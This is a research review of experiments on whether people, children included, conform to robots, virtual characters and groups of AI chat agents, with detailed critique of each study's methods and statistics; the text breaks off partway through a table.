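Virtual reality lets researchers use confederates who look human and behave identically in every session. *Social Conformity in Immersive Virtual Environments* (Kyrlitsias, Michael-Grigoriou and colleagues, 2020) analysed data from 38 volunteers who wore headsets and sat in a virtual room with four animated characters. The characters answered aloud before the volunteers did. Volunteers saw each set of lines for five seconds, which made the task harder.

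Each scored set of lines appeared twice, once with the characters answering correctly and once with them answering wrongly. Participants made an average of 1.47 more errors out of six when the characters were wrong, a difference of about 25 percentage points. This difference probably overstates net conformity, because the characters' correct answers would have prevented some errors, as in Asch's experiment. The correct answers may have helped considerably, since participants saw the lines so briefly.

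The experiment mainly tested the effect of eye contact. The characters turned to look at whoever was answering for 20 of the participants, and looked straight ahead for the other 18. Eye contact gave participants a stronger sense that the characters were present with them and made them less confident in their own answers, but it did not significantly increase conformity. The researchers suggest that participants used the characters as a source of information and did not much care whether they seemed human. That is plausible, but with so few participants, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect of eye contact.

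In an earlier virtual-reality experiment by the same team, only 4 of 52 participants conformed at all, compared with 63 percent in the new one. For the new experiment, the researchers made the task harder, asked participants to introduce themselves to the characters, and used a better headset, so it is unclear which change explains the difference. Some of the 63 percent may also have been counted by chance, because one extra error was enough to count as conforming.

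Kyrlitsias and colleagues also review two experiments that did not use headsets. In one, people followed groups of computers or on-screen characters only when the task was ambiguous. In the other, which compared computers, robots and humans, people conformed more when the task was ambiguous, but how human the group was made no difference.

### Moral judgments

Bocian, Gonidis and colleagues (2024), in *Moral conformity in a digital world*, studied judgments of character instead of lines. Students read 20 short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a woman spanking her child with a spatula for getting bad grades, and privately judged whether each person was mainly good or mainly bad. About two weeks later they judged the same people again, after hearing or seeing three others give answers that always contradicted the student's earlier one.

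In Poland, 103 students did the task in a room with human confederates and changed 43 percent of their answers. In Britain, 138 students did the same task in virtual reality. They changed 30 percent of their answers when they believed people controlled the other characters and 26 percent when they believed AI did.

The researchers had deliberately chosen behaviour that people found only moderately wrong, so some students would have changed their answers anyway, and these percentages count those changes as conformity. Nobody answered twice without a group in between, so the percentages can't be corrected to show net conformity.

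Bocian and colleagues reply that moral judgments are fairly stable, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 between answers given a week or so apart. But this still leaves room for many changes. If opinion is evenly split between "good" and "bad", and r is the correlation between the first and second answers, then

share of answers that change = (1 − r)/2

which gives 15 to 20 percent. If the correlations instead describe ratings on a finer scale, and "good" and "bad" are simply its upper and lower halves, 25 to 30 percent of answers would change (assuming the ratings follow a bell curve). That would account for all the changes in virtual reality. It would not account for the 43 percent in the room with people, so that result is better evidence of conformity.

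The researchers' significance tests don't solve this problem. They used McNemar's test, which here compares how many students switched from "good" to "bad" with how many switched the other way. The group pushed students in both directions, depending on their earlier answers, so strong conformity could produce equal numbers of both switches. For example, 56 of 103 students changed their minds about a cheerleader who booed her own school's team, but the numbers switching in each direction did not differ significantly (P = .89).

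The comparison between characters controlled by people and by AI is more reliable, because both groups of students should have changed about the same number of answers without any pressure. Conformity to the AI characters was 4 percentage points lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 9 points lower to 1 point higher. This suggests the AI label made little difference. But if the characters caused few of the changes, there was little conformity for the label to reduce.

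Bocian and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with a virtual blackjack table, where people changed their bets to match the other players. It made no difference either whether they believed the other players were people or computers. In virtual reality, what people believe about who controls a character may matter less than how the character looks and acts.

### Which explanation fits best

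The table below compares the experiments.

| Study | Participants | Source of wrong or opposing answers | Task | Result | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beckner and colleagues | 78 | Four robots or four people | Lines and past tenses | People had an effect; robots had no significant effect | Separate groups answered alone; poor baseline for hard lines |
| Elson and colleagues | 119 | Seven robots in a video call | Lines | 48% conformed at least once | Share of people, not net conformity |
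| Shiomi and Hagita, 2016 | 20 | Six robots | Very similar lines | No significant conformity | No test of conformity against answering alone |
| Shiomi and Hagita, 2019 | 54 | Two, four or six robots | Very similar lines | Six robots had the most influence | Nobody answered alone |
| Salomons and colleagues, 2018 | 30 | Three robots | Card game | 29% changed answers, against 6% in the control group | Good control group; very small |
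| Salomons and colleagues, 2021 | 63 | Three robots | Subjective game | More conformity with more information, and when knowingly in a minority | Being in a minority is also information |
| Qin and colleagues | Adults | People and one robot | Lines | Conformity to the group; less with a robot dissenter | People may supply most of the pressure |
| Kyrlitsias and colleagues | 38 | Four virtual characters | Lines shown for five seconds | About 25 points more errors | Public data; baseline probably too low |
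| Bocian and colleagues | 103 and 138 | Three people or three virtual characters | Moral judgments | 43% changed with people; 30% and 26% with virtual characters | Public data; no control group |

Only two experiments come close to directly replicating Asch with robots in place of all the confederates: the easy lines in Beckner and colleagues' experiment and the adult part of Vollmer and colleagues'. Neither found a significant effect of the robots. Elson and colleagues kept the lines but moved the task online. The other experiments changed the task or the make-up of the group, so their positive results do not contradict the two replications.

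Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, is rare in these studies. Bocian and colleagues preregistered a single study but later split it in two without registering the new version. Beckner and colleagues, Kyrlitsias and colleagues, and Salomons and colleagues (2018) don't mention preregistration in their papers.

Human presence explains why people influenced adults on clear questions when robots did not. But it can't explain the robots' influence in the card game, where all the other players were robots. Ambiguity explains more, since most of the experiments that found an effect used hard or subjective questions. But ambiguity is not enough by itself, because the robots in Beckner and colleagues' study had little effect even on verbs with two acceptable past tenses.

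Differences in how competent the robots seemed fit the whole pattern best. People will use the robots' opinion only if they don't already know the answer and the robots seem likely to be right. Robots are not an obvious authority on English grammar. In the line task, Beckner and colleagues' robots also gave 30 wrong answers in a row after three correct ones, while the robots in the card game were right in half of the critical rounds. However, this explanation comes after the fact, and the experiments differ in many other ways. To test it, researchers could keep the questions the same and randomly assign people to robots that have just been mostly right or mostly wrong. If the explanation is correct, people should follow the robots with the better record more often, especially on questions they find hard.

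## How children and teenagers respond, and what age changes

A robot's influence on children is hard to interpret without knowing how often children follow other people. Four-year-olds follow others about as often as the students in Asch's experiment did, but mostly when others can hear their answers. Fewer experiments have used machines, and most of those involved a single robot or doll, so they measure how far children follow one source rather than a group that agrees.

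### How children conform to people

In Walker and Andrade's (1996) version of Asch's experiment, 85 percent of children aged 3 to 5 went along with three classmates, compared with 42 percent of children aged 6 to 8. The 85 percent figure is hard to trust, because *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* suggests that children this young may not have understood the task and simply copied the others. The youngest group also had only two critical trials, partly because their classmates were difficult to instruct as confederates (Haun and Tomasello, 2011, *Conformity to Peer Pressure in Preschool Children*).

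Haun and Tomasello tested 24 groups of four-year-olds who knew each other from kindergarten in Germany, without using confederates. The four children in each group sat in separate booths, each with a picture book, and said aloud whether the animal on one page was the father, mother or baby of the animal family on the opposite page. One child's book secretly differed from the other three on 12 of the 18 questions. That child always answered last, and on those 12 questions heard the other three honestly give an answer that looked wrong in the child's own book.

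These children gave the majority's answer on 37.5 percent of critical trials. They were right 97 percent of the time when they pointed silently to their answers before and after this part of the session. Net conformity was therefore about 36 percentage points, as in Asch's experiment. With so few children, the margin of error is about 15 points either way. Girls conformed twice as often as boys, but this difference did not appear in a second experiment.

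The second experiment, with 18 new groups, compared public and private answers. A lamp in each booth signaled whether the child should speak or point silently, which hid the answer from the others. Children conformed on 31.5 percent of critical trials when they spoke and 9.3 percent when they pointed. If they had mainly treated the others' answers as evidence, they should have followed them about as often in private. Privacy reduced conformity by about 70 percent, compared with about a sixth in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment with students.

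Other experiments also suggest that young children often go along without being convinced. Corriveau and Harris (2010) showed preschoolers a group of adults who picked the wrong line as the longest, and the children sometimes picked it too. But when the children had to choose the longest line to build a bridge for a toy rabbit, they relied on what they saw.

Lee and Song (2024), in *The influence of observers on children's conformity in moral judgment behavior*, showed Korean three-year-olds pictures of kind acts, such as sharing a toy. The children then watched a video in which three adults said these acts were not okay. With only the experimenter present, children switched to the adults' view on 20 percent of trials. When two more adults sat nearby and watched in silence, the children switched on 53 percent. In a second experiment, the silent adults either wore headsets that kept them from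 hearing the child or had the headsets around their necks. Children conformed on 7 percent of trials when the adults could not hear and 40 percent when they could.

Lee and Song had only 15 children in each condition. They report that significantly more children conformed when observers were present or could hear, but neither result is significant under an exact test, which suits such small samples better (P = .07 and .11). The effect is probably real, since both experiments found a difference in the same direction and Haun and Tomasello found something similar.

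Children can also come to accept a group's view privately. In the study of persistence, 41 children aged 5 and 6 rated the attractiveness of 90 faces and saw how a group of other children had supposedly rated them. They rated the faces again half an hour later, with no other children present. Six-year-olds raised their ratings by 0.44 points more for faces the group had rated higher than they had than for faces the group had rated lower. Among another 37 six-year-olds, who waited a day, the gap was 0.30 points. That gap was not quite significant in the main comparison (P = .063), but it was significant when the researchers used only faces that the children had first rated near the middle of the scale.

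The researchers conclude that six-year-olds conformed and five-year-olds did not. But the five-year-olds' ratings moved in the same direction, by 0.20 points, and the difference between the ages was not significant (P = .087). Vollmer and colleagues' comparison of children and adults has the same problem.

Studies disagree about how conformity changes later in childhood. Walker and Andrade found that it declined between the ages of 3 and 17, while Costanzo and Shaw (1966) found that it rose and then fell across four groups aged from 7 to 21. A researcher who finds that older children follow robots less than younger children do therefore can't tell from these studies whether they also follow people less.

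### Substitutes for child confederates

Researchers seldom train children as confederates, partly because it is difficult. Williams, Breazeal and colleagues (2018), in *My Doll Says It’s OK*, decided that it would be unethical to train a child for the part. The usual alternatives each have a cost:

| Substitute | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Different pictures | All the children answer honestly, but one sees a different picture, through polarising glasses or in an altered book | Researchers can't script the majority, whose honest mistakes may break its unanimity |
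| People on video | The child watches recordings of people giving wrong answers | The people can't hear the child, so there may be less pressure to please them |
| A live adult | An adult sits with the child and gives the wrong answers | Children may be obeying an adult |
| No human group | Researchers compare robots only with children answering alone | Nobody can tell whether people would have had more influence |

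Hanayama and Mori used the glasses with children aged 6 and 7. Four children looked at the same display, but one child's lenses let through a different image, and that child made more errors. Haun and Tomasello used altered books on the same principle. They had to exclude six groups across their two experiments because the children in the majority disagreed with each other too often.

Of the substitutes, a live adult is the hardest to compare with a machine. An adult and a small robot differ in age, size and authority as well as in being human, so a difference in their influence could have several causes. Altered pictures allow a fairer comparison, because researchers could record real children's answers and program robots to repeat them.

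### Consent, deception and debriefing

Young children can't legally consent to research, so researchers ask parents for consent and children for assent, their own agreement to take part. In *The Minds That Matter* (Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi, 2025), parents signed a form and children aged 6 to 9 were asked to agree aloud. Children in a conformity test can't be fully informed when they agree, because knowing that the others will answer wrongly would defeat the test. Their right to stop at any time therefore matters more, and one child in Haun and Tomasello's first experiment used it.

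Debriefing, in which researchers explain the deception afterwards, is also harder with young children. Haun and Tomasello's experimenter pretended to discover that she had mixed up one of the books, and showed everyone the difference. This kept the child from looking foolish in front of the others, but it was a second deception. Lee and Song's experimenter told each child that the adults on the video were mistaken, asked the question again and gave stickers for the right answer. This is sensible when the wrong answer is a moral one, although a child who has just followed three adults may change their answer only because another adult told them to.

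Researchers can give older children a fuller explanation. González-Oliveras and colleagues used a robot to mislead teenagers about geometry, then told the students that the robot had been wrong on purpose and explained the correct solution. They also did not tell the teacher how each student performed. Researchers should correct wrong answers in the same session with children of any age, because the study of persistence suggests that a group's influence can last at least a day.

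### A doll that said bad behaviour was okay

Williams and colleagues tested whether a talking doll could change children's judgments of right and wrong. The doll, My Friend Cayla, looks and sounds like a toddler and can't move or see. A researcher used a phone app to control what it said. Of the 40 children, aged 4 to 10, 14 had no partner, 14 had an adult partner and 12 had the doll.

The children first watched five videos on a tablet and answered a question in each about whether something was "OK or not OK". Two questions were moral (teasing and hitting another child), and three were about social conventions (taking out a toy at snack time, standing during story time and wearing a costume to daycare). Children with a partner then played noughts and crosses with it and answered the questions again. This time the partner answered first and always said the behaviour was okay, but it did not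 argue if the child disagreed.

The researchers counted how often children changed their answers from "not OK" to "OK". Compared with children with no partner, those with the adult changed significantly more answers overall (P = .004) and on conventions (P = .012), but not on moral questions (P = .208). Those with the doll also changed significantly more answers overall (P = .048) and on moral questions (P = .033), but not on conventions (P = .142).

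This surprised the researchers, because children usually conform more easily on questions about conventions. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2016), whose procedure the researchers adapted, found that pattern in 132 preschoolers who had watched two other children give wrong answers. Williams and colleagues suggest that conformity may work differently with a smart toy.

The evidence for that is weak. Williams and colleagues do not report how many children changed a moral answer, but their statistics are consistent with six of the 12 children with the doll doing so, four of the 14 with the adult and none of the 14 without a partner. If those counts are right, an exact test gives P = .004 for the doll's effect on moral answers, which is stronger evidence than the published P value suggests. But the difference between the doll and the adult could easily be due to chance (P = .42).

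It is also unclear why the children changed their answers. Williams and colleagues suggest that some were testing the doll. After the doll approved of teasing, one child stared at it and chose "Not OK". On the next question, the child looked at it again, then chose "OK" for that question and the next two. A child might do this out of curiosity, without thinking the doll was right or wanting its approval. The experiment also used only one doll, so it can't show how agreement among several dolls would change the effect.

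Thirty-one of the children went on to a test of disobedience. A researcher gave each child a box containing a treat, asked the child not to look inside and left the room for up to five minutes. Once a minute the partner encouraged the child to look, first by mentioning the surprise and finally by saying "Look inside the box". Eight children opened it early, six of them with the adult. Children waited an average of 3 minutes 51 seconds with the adult, 4 minutes 53 seconds with no partner and 4 minutes 58 seconds with the doll.

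Several children told the doll off, and one moved the box away and called the doll "very naughty". The doll clearly had less influence than the adult, but only eight children did this task with it. If it could persuade one child in five, it would still fail to persuade any of the eight about 17 percent of the time. The result may also reflect Cayla more than machines in general, since some children treated it as a younger child who needed to learn the rules.

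### Accurate and inaccurate robots

Other experiments test selective trust, which means relying more on sources that have been right before. Typically, a robot or a person names some objects correctly or incorrectly, then gives a name for an object the child has never seen. The child can't know the right answer, so these experiments mostly measure informational influence.

In *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, Li and Yow (2024) had 120 children aged 3 to 5 in Singapore watch either a robot or an adult name familiar objects. Children of every age accepted new words from an accurate robot about as readily as from an accurate adult. The younger children trusted an inaccurate robot less than an inaccurate adult, while the older ones distrusted both about equally.

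*School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) examined how trust changed when a partner who had been right started being wrong. In an online game, 168 children aged 4 to 7 guessed which of three made-up words named a strange object. Before each guess, they saw a video in which either a Nao robot or a young woman suggested a word. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four, and the children learned the result after each round.

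In the first round, 62 percent of children followed the robot and 61 percent followed the woman, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. More than half still followed the partner after the first mistake. By the last round, 11 to 25 percent did, depending on who the partner was and how the partner reacted to mistakes. The game may have sped up this decline, because in the last four rounds it counted any word except the partner's as correct.

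Older children followed the partner less, whether it was a robot or a person. While the partner was still accurate, the odds that a child followed it fell by about a quarter with each year of age. Flanagan and colleagues then ran the word game with 168 adults, who were more trusting than the older children. Children of 6 and 7 were therefore the most sceptical people in the study, which is the opposite of what Vollmer and colleagues' title suggests. But the tasks were different, because the adults in Vollmer and colleagues' study could see the right answer and nobody in the word game could.

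Older children trusted a robot that apologised for its mistakes more than a person who did the same (P = .034). This result needs replication before it guides robot design, because each condition had 28 children and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

Experiments in which children choose between a robot and a person have found opposite effects of age. *Shall I Trust You?* (2020) found that three-year-olds were more inclined to trust people and seven-year-olds to trust robots, according to *Who will you imitate?* (Pusceddu, Cocchella and colleagues, 2025). PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* describes an experiment in which younger children preferred the robot and older ones increasingly preferred the person.

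A meta-analysis by Stower and Calvo-Barajas does not resolve this conflict. It pooled 20 studies, selected from 414 papers, on how a robot's body and behaviour affect children's trust in it, both as a companion and as a source of knowledge. Its conclusions are tentative, and it recommends that researchers use simpler designs, calculate the necessary sample size in advance and report their statistics more clearly.

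### Older children and teenagers

Pusceddu and colleagues studied 72 Italian pupils aged 9 to 14, who played an imitation game in groups of four. A Nao robot named an action, the pupils mimed it, and the robot then showed its own version. Two of the robot's four gestures were ordinary and two were odd. For "fly", it held out its arms and tilted like a gliding plane, while most pupils had flapped theirs. Finally, the robot and pupils performed all the actions together to music.

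Pupils used the robot's version of the two odd gestures, or something close to it, 21.5 percent of the time before they had seen it and 43.8 percent afterwards. The ordinary gestures hardly changed, which suggests the pupils did not become more erratic as the game went on. The robot probably influenced them, but copying is natural in an imitation game, and there was no wrong answer to resist. Many pupils may have joined in for fun.

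The pupils also seemed to pay attention to each other. In ten of the groups, one pupil usually moved first. When that pupil copied the robot's odd gesture, the others did so 71 percent of the time, versus 25 percent when the first mover did not. Pupils may have followed a classmate more than the robot, but the researchers acknowledge that classmates could also have similar habits. Their test also treated 60 performances from ten groups as independent. In a better test, researchers would secretly ask a randomly chosen pupil to copy the robot or not.

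In González-Oliveras and colleagues' experiment, a robot had a more striking effect on 22 Swedish students, whose average age was 16.5. Each student worked through a geometry problem with a Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. An experimenter in the room secretly chose its lines from a script. The robot cooperated on two easy parts, then claimed that one angle was four times as large as another when it was only twice as large. All the students showed that they knew how to reach the correct answer, 21 of them before the robot disagreed.

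Fourteen of the 22 students adopted the robot's wrong solution. Three did so as soon as it disagreed, and the other 11 gave in during a debate in which the robot could use up to six arguments, such as that the angle looked four times as large. The total of 14 therefore mostly measures persuasion by argument. The three immediate changes are closer to conformity, but even they followed a single robot's opinion, and 3 out of 22 is compatible with a true rate from 3 to 35 percent.

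The experiment had no control group. Some students might have changed their answers if a person had made the same arguments, if the arguments had appeared on paper, or if someone had asked whether they were sure. All 22 students came from one class in a technical programme, and 19 were male.

Students who held out against the arguments had rated themselves better at maths beforehand and reported using AI chatbots less than those who gave in. These differences were large, but they come from only 19 students. They also do not show that using chatbots makes teenagers easier to persuade, because students who are less confident in maths might both use chatbots more and give in more easily.

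In the study by González-Oliveras and colleagues, students who had given in to the arguments trusted the robot's mathematical knowledge more than before right after the task, while those who had resisted trusted it less. About ten minutes later, before the debriefing, the gap had narrowed. The researchers do not claim that the students' beliefs had changed permanently. Asking the students to solve a similar problem alone would have been a better test of private acceptance.

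Neither experiment used a chatbot based on a language model. No controlled test of children's conformity to such a chatbot has been found, although one may exist. The closest study is *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), in which 115 children and teenagers aged 8 to 18 built their own chatbots. When a child's instructions were vague or inconsistent, the software secretly rewrote the chatbot's replies to make them wrong. The researchers wanted to see how children dealt with these errors, but they did not measure whether a child gave up a correct answer because of the chatbot.

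Their study suggests that age affects what children mean by trust. Pupils aged 10 to 13 made their chatbots sound more confident than those aged 14 to 18. Some of the younger pupils built chatbots that gave wrong answers on purpose and still called them trustworthy, because the chatbots did what the pupils intended. Older students were more likely to associate trust with openness about uncertainty. Children of different ages may therefore understand the question differently when researchers ask whether they "trust" a chatbot.

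### What changes with age

If older children follow robots less than younger ones do, they may be less willing to follow anyone, or they may see robots differently. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to test a human and a robot source at each age. Both sources would lose influence with age if children became less willing to follow anyone, while a change in how children see robots would alter the gap between the human's influence and the robot's.

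Flanagan and colleagues' word game had this design. Its results mostly fit a general decline, since older children followed both partners less. Li and Yow's results suggest that the gap itself changes between the ages of 3 and 5, but only for sources that make mistakes. Neither experiment set a child against a unanimous group, so the decline might not extend to conformity pressure. Vollmer and colleagues used a group of robots but had no human group for the children, so they could not separate the two explanations.

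Children's ideas about robots change with age. In Flanagan and colleagues' study, younger children were more likely than older ones to say that the robot had feelings, could think for itself and was like a person. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi described identical-looking robots with different abilities to 287 children aged 6 to 9. From about age 7 or 8, children began to distinguish between the robots. When they wanted facts, they trusted a robot that could remember and work things out over one that could feel happy or sad.

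It is less certain that these ideas affect whether children follow a robot. Flanagan and colleagues found no link between trust and the belief that the robot could think or tell good from bad, but children who believed it knew many answers trusted it more. Williams and colleagues found no link between children's ratings of the doll and their conformity, though only 10 or 11 children gave ratings. The best guess is that seeing a robot as knowledgeable matters more than seeing it as a person, which would also fit the evidence on adults.

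It is unknown whether these changes continue through adolescence. The geometry experiment covered a single age group and had no human partner for comparison. Pusceddu and colleagues tested pupils of several ages, but too few to analyse age separately.

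## How groups of AI agents shift opinions and decisions in text chat

Software agents are much easier to duplicate than robots. A developer can fill a group chat with any number of agents, all running on the same language model and instructed to agree. These agents have no bodies or voices, so any conformity pressure has to come from what they write.

In four experiments published between 2024 and 2026, adults chatted by text with several AI agents or saw advice from several. They often changed their answers when the agents agreed with each other, especially on questions with a right answer, and changed them less when the agents disagreed. There is much weaker evidence that people changed their answers to fit in with the agents rather than because they thought the agents were well informed.

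### The same arguments from one, three or five agents

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested whether a set of arguments is more persuasive when split among several agents. They recruited 94 adults online and randomly assigned them to chat with one, three or five agents, which the participants knew were AI. Each person discussed whether to allow self-driving cars on the roads and whether violent video games promote violence in young people. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and opposed it on the other.

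The researchers wrote the arguments in advance. A lone agent made all of them, in the same order as the larger groups, whose agents took turns. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, added only short acknowledgements and questions. This is a strength of the design because it separates the number of agents from what they say.

Participants rated their opinions on a six-point scale before and after the conversations. When the agents disagreed with them, participants' opinions moved 0.51 points towards the view of a group of three agents and 0.16 points away from the view of a single agent. Based on the published standard deviations, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between these two shifts is about 0.2 to 1.1 points. Five agents did not shift opinions significantly more than one did.

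The effect came from one topic, video games, where opinions moved 0.33 points towards three agents and 0.22 points away from one. On self-driving cars, the number of agents made no difference (P = .92). Song and colleagues analysed the same answers twice, once by topic and once by whether the agents agreed with the participant, so the significant results for video games (P ≈ .02) and for disagreement (P ≈ .03) do not confirm each other. Neither would be significant after a standard correction for four tests, which would lower the threshold to .0125.

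The researchers also report that agreeing agents made people's opinions more extreme. Opinions moved further from the middle of the scale with five agents (0.58 points) than with three (0.13), but neither group differed significantly from people with one agent (0.25). This result is also fragile because the researchers found no significant effect when they measured movement towards the agents. For someone who stays on the same side of the scale, moving towards agreeing agents is the same change as becoming more extreme.

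The group and single-agent conversations differed in more than the number of agents. Agents in groups praised each other's points, and the host, another AI agent that ran the discussion, sometimes remarked that they all agreed. Neither could happen with a single agent. Such remarks are a normal part of group pressure, but three agents that never mention each other might have less influence.

### What people felt and what they believed

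After the conversations, Song and colleagues asked participants whether they had felt any pressure to agree. One person who talked with a single agent said yes (3 percent), as did four who talked with three agents (12 percent) and six who talked with five (20 percent). Some described feeling left out, and one compared the agents to a high school clique. The rise is plausible, but only 11 people reported pressure, and an exact test comparing one agent with five gives P = .053.

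Ratings of normative influence on a seven-point scale also rose, from 2.9 with one agent to about 3.8 with five. At both group sizes, the paper reports identical averages and standard deviations for agents that agreed with the user and agents that disagreed. This is probably a copying error, so the figures for at least one of these conditions are unreliable.

The participants with five agents were also, on average, about seven years younger than the others, and younger people in that group reported more pressure. If the same relationship held between the groups, age would explain roughly a third of the difference in ratings.

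Younger participants also changed their opinions more than older ones, but only when they talked to three agents, and the difference was clearly significant only for video games. The researchers write that younger participants were more easily influenced in every condition, which contradicts their results for one and five agents. They also suggest using groups of agents to persuade young people, for example not to smoke, but the experiment gives little support for this because all the participants were adults.

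Ratings of informational influence did not rise significantly with the number of agents. Song and colleagues conclude that groups of agents exert normative but not informational influence. But one of the two statements that measured informational influence was "My decision was influenced by the opinion of the agent(s)", which someone who gave in to social pressure could also agree with. Ratings like these are therefore a weak way to tell the two kinds of influence apart.

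The opinion ratings, however, suggest that the shift may include some private acceptance. Participants gave their final ratings in a survey after the agents had finished talking, so someone who had agreed only to avoid conflict could have gone back to their original view. The survey came too soon afterwards to show whether the change lasted.

### Panels that agree and panels that split

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied decisions with a right answer. They recruited 348 adults through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each person made 50 predictions of one kind: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year in the 1990s, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. Participants gave an answer, read advice from a panel of several AI advisers answering the same question, and then gave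 a final answer.

Each adviser was a decision tree rather than a chatbot. A decision tree is a simple program that makes a prediction from a series of yes-or-no questions about the person's profile. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, turned the main factors behind each tree's prediction into a short written explanation. Every tree was right on exactly 70 percent of the 50 cases, while participants were right on 64 percent before they saw any advice. Participants could not reply to the advisers, so the task was more like reading several reports than taking part in a group conversation.

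In the main experiment, 260 people had panels of one, three or five advisers. Final answers were more accurate with three advisers than with one in the income task (74 percent against 71) and the dating task (68 against 64), but not in the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task. Panel size did not significantly affect how often people switched to the panel's majority answer after first disagreeing with it.

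Agreement within the panel greatly reduced self-reliance, the share of initially correct answers that a user keeps when the AI advice is wrong. In the income task with three advisers, people kept 21 percent of their correct answers when the panel was unanimous and 60 percent when it was split. The equivalent figures were 42 and 75 percent for reoffending, and 32 and 65 percent for dating.

People had trouble telling when a unanimous panel was wrong. In the income task, they switched to its answer 90 percent of the time when it was right and 79 percent when it was wrong. Following the panel was still fairly reasonable, since three advisers that agreed would be right 93 percent of the time if their errors were independent. Their real accuracy was probably lower, because they all learned from the same data and would have shared some mistakes.

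Disagreement among the three income advisers made people more likely to keep their own answers, whether right or wrong. When one adviser disagreed with the other two, people kept more of their correct answers but accepted only 46 percent of the majority's useful corrections, down from 90 percent.

The main weakness is that the researchers did not randomize when the advisers agreed. The trees tended to agree on profiles that pointed clearly to one answer and split on ambiguous ones. A person shown a clear profile might change an answer after advice from only one AI. Some of the gap between unanimous and split panels therefore probably comes from the profiles themselves.

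Some of the self-reliance figures also rest on very few people. A participant counts toward them only if their first answer is correct and the panel is wrong. In the dating task with five advisers, self-reliance against unanimous panels averaged 44 percent, with a standard deviation of 53 points. Because scores range from 0 to 100, a standard deviation that large means that at most nine of the 32 participants had a score.

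### Group size compared with Asch

In Asch's experiment, conformity rose steeply as the number of confederates increased to three, then levelled off. Song and colleagues also found that three agents had more influence than one, but that five had no clear advantage over three. They suggest that five opposing agents caused reactance, in which people resist persuasion because it seems to threaten their freedom to choose. An older experiment by Fujiwara and colleagues, described by Sasaki and Inaba, gives this some support, as additional AI persuaders made people feel more alienated and less likely to be persuaded.

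Song and colleagues did not measure reactance. They report that when the agents disagreed with the user, opinion change did not differ significantly between three agents and five. With about 30 people per group, the apparent drop from three agents to five may be due to chance. A real drop would also differ from the plateau Asch found.

At first, Tsuchiya and Baba's finding that panel size had no significant effect on switching seems to contradict Asch. But Asch's majorities were unanimous, while larger AI panels often split. The next table separates their results by how the advisers voted. It shows how often people who first disagreed with the majority switched to its answer:

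| Advisers' votes | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| 3–0 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 5–0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 2–1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 4–1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3–2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

When panels are unanimous, switching rises steeply from one adviser to three and more slowly from three to five, much as in Asch's results. The rise from one to three is probably somewhat exaggerated, because people with one adviser saw every kind of case, including those that would have split a larger panel.

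The table also allows a rough test of whether unanimity matters beyond the number of votes. If advisers are equally accurate and make independent errors, the strength of their evidence depends only on the margin, the number of votes for an answer minus the number against. Votes of 3–0 and 4–1 both have a margin of three, so someone who weighed the votes correctly would follow them equally often. People followed the 3–0 panels more often in all three tasks, by an average of 16 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval about 7 to 26).

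This fits Asch's finding that one dissenter can greatly weaken a majority. But the 3–0 panels probably also had clearer cases, which could produce the same difference. Even if unanimity caused the whole gap, the effect need not be social pressure. People may respond to the percentage of advisers who agree, or take one adviser's objection as a sign that the case is difficult.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

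Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, randomly varied how much the agents agreed with one another. Each of 127 adults in Britain and the United States chatted with three GPT-4o agents about one question of fact, such as whether koalas are bears, and one question of value, such as whether customers must always leave a tip. Participants marked their opinion on a scale from −50 to +50 before the chat and after each of four rounds of messages.

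The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups:

- **Majority:** all three agents opposed the participant throughout.
- **Minority:** one agent opposed the participant and two supported them.
- **Diffusion:** one agent opposed the participant at first, and the other two changed sides in the third and fourth rounds.

On questions of fact, opinions changed more in the majority group than in the diffusion group after every round, and more than in the minority group after the last two rounds. The final differences were about 1.0 and 0.75 standard deviations, respectively. On questions of value, the three groups barely differed.

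These figures are for absolute change, which counts movement in either direction. A participant who moved away from the agents' position, from +20 to +40, contributes as much as one who moved toward it, from +20 to 0. When the researchers took direction into account and corrected for multiple comparisons, they found no reliable differences between the groups for either kind of question.

The direction of the averages fits conformity. Across both questions and all four rounds, the researchers' model estimated that opinions moved about 8 points away from the participant's first position in the majority group, 5 points away in the minority group, and about 1 point the other way in the diffusion group. The overall difference between the groups was significant (P = .033). The effect is probably real but much smaller than the figures for absolute change suggest.

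The agents opposed whatever the participant had first said, so on factual questions they sometimes argued for the right answer. Some participants may therefore have changed their answers because they learned they were wrong.

The diffusion result differs from Asch's finding that a partner stopped protecting people from the majority's pressure after joining the majority. In Lee and Lee's study, participants who lost two supporters changed less than those whom all three agents had opposed from the start. The researchers suggest that abrupt reversals made some agents less credible. Participants who lost their supporters also faced all three agents for only one round, which may have been too short for the pressure to build.

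After each task, Lee and Lee also asked participants whether social pressure had led them to give an answer they didn't believe, and whether their beliefs had changed. These are the right questions for separating public compliance from private acceptance, although a private retest some days later would be better evidence.

### Watching another AI give in

Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested a different kind of influence, from an AI that is itself the target of persuasion. One agent tried to persuade people to eat regular or balanced meals. In some conversations, a second agent, Yuu, joined as a fellow listener. Yuu was doubtful at first, then either accepted the advice in the third of five turns or stayed unconvinced.

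The researchers recruited 480 people in Japan, with 120 in each of four conditions, which makes this the largest of the four experiments. One group talked only to the persuader. The next table compares the other groups' average attitude change with that group's, on a five-point scale, using the differences that the researchers report:

| Yuu's behaviour | Difference from the persuader alone | Significant? |
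|---|---|---|
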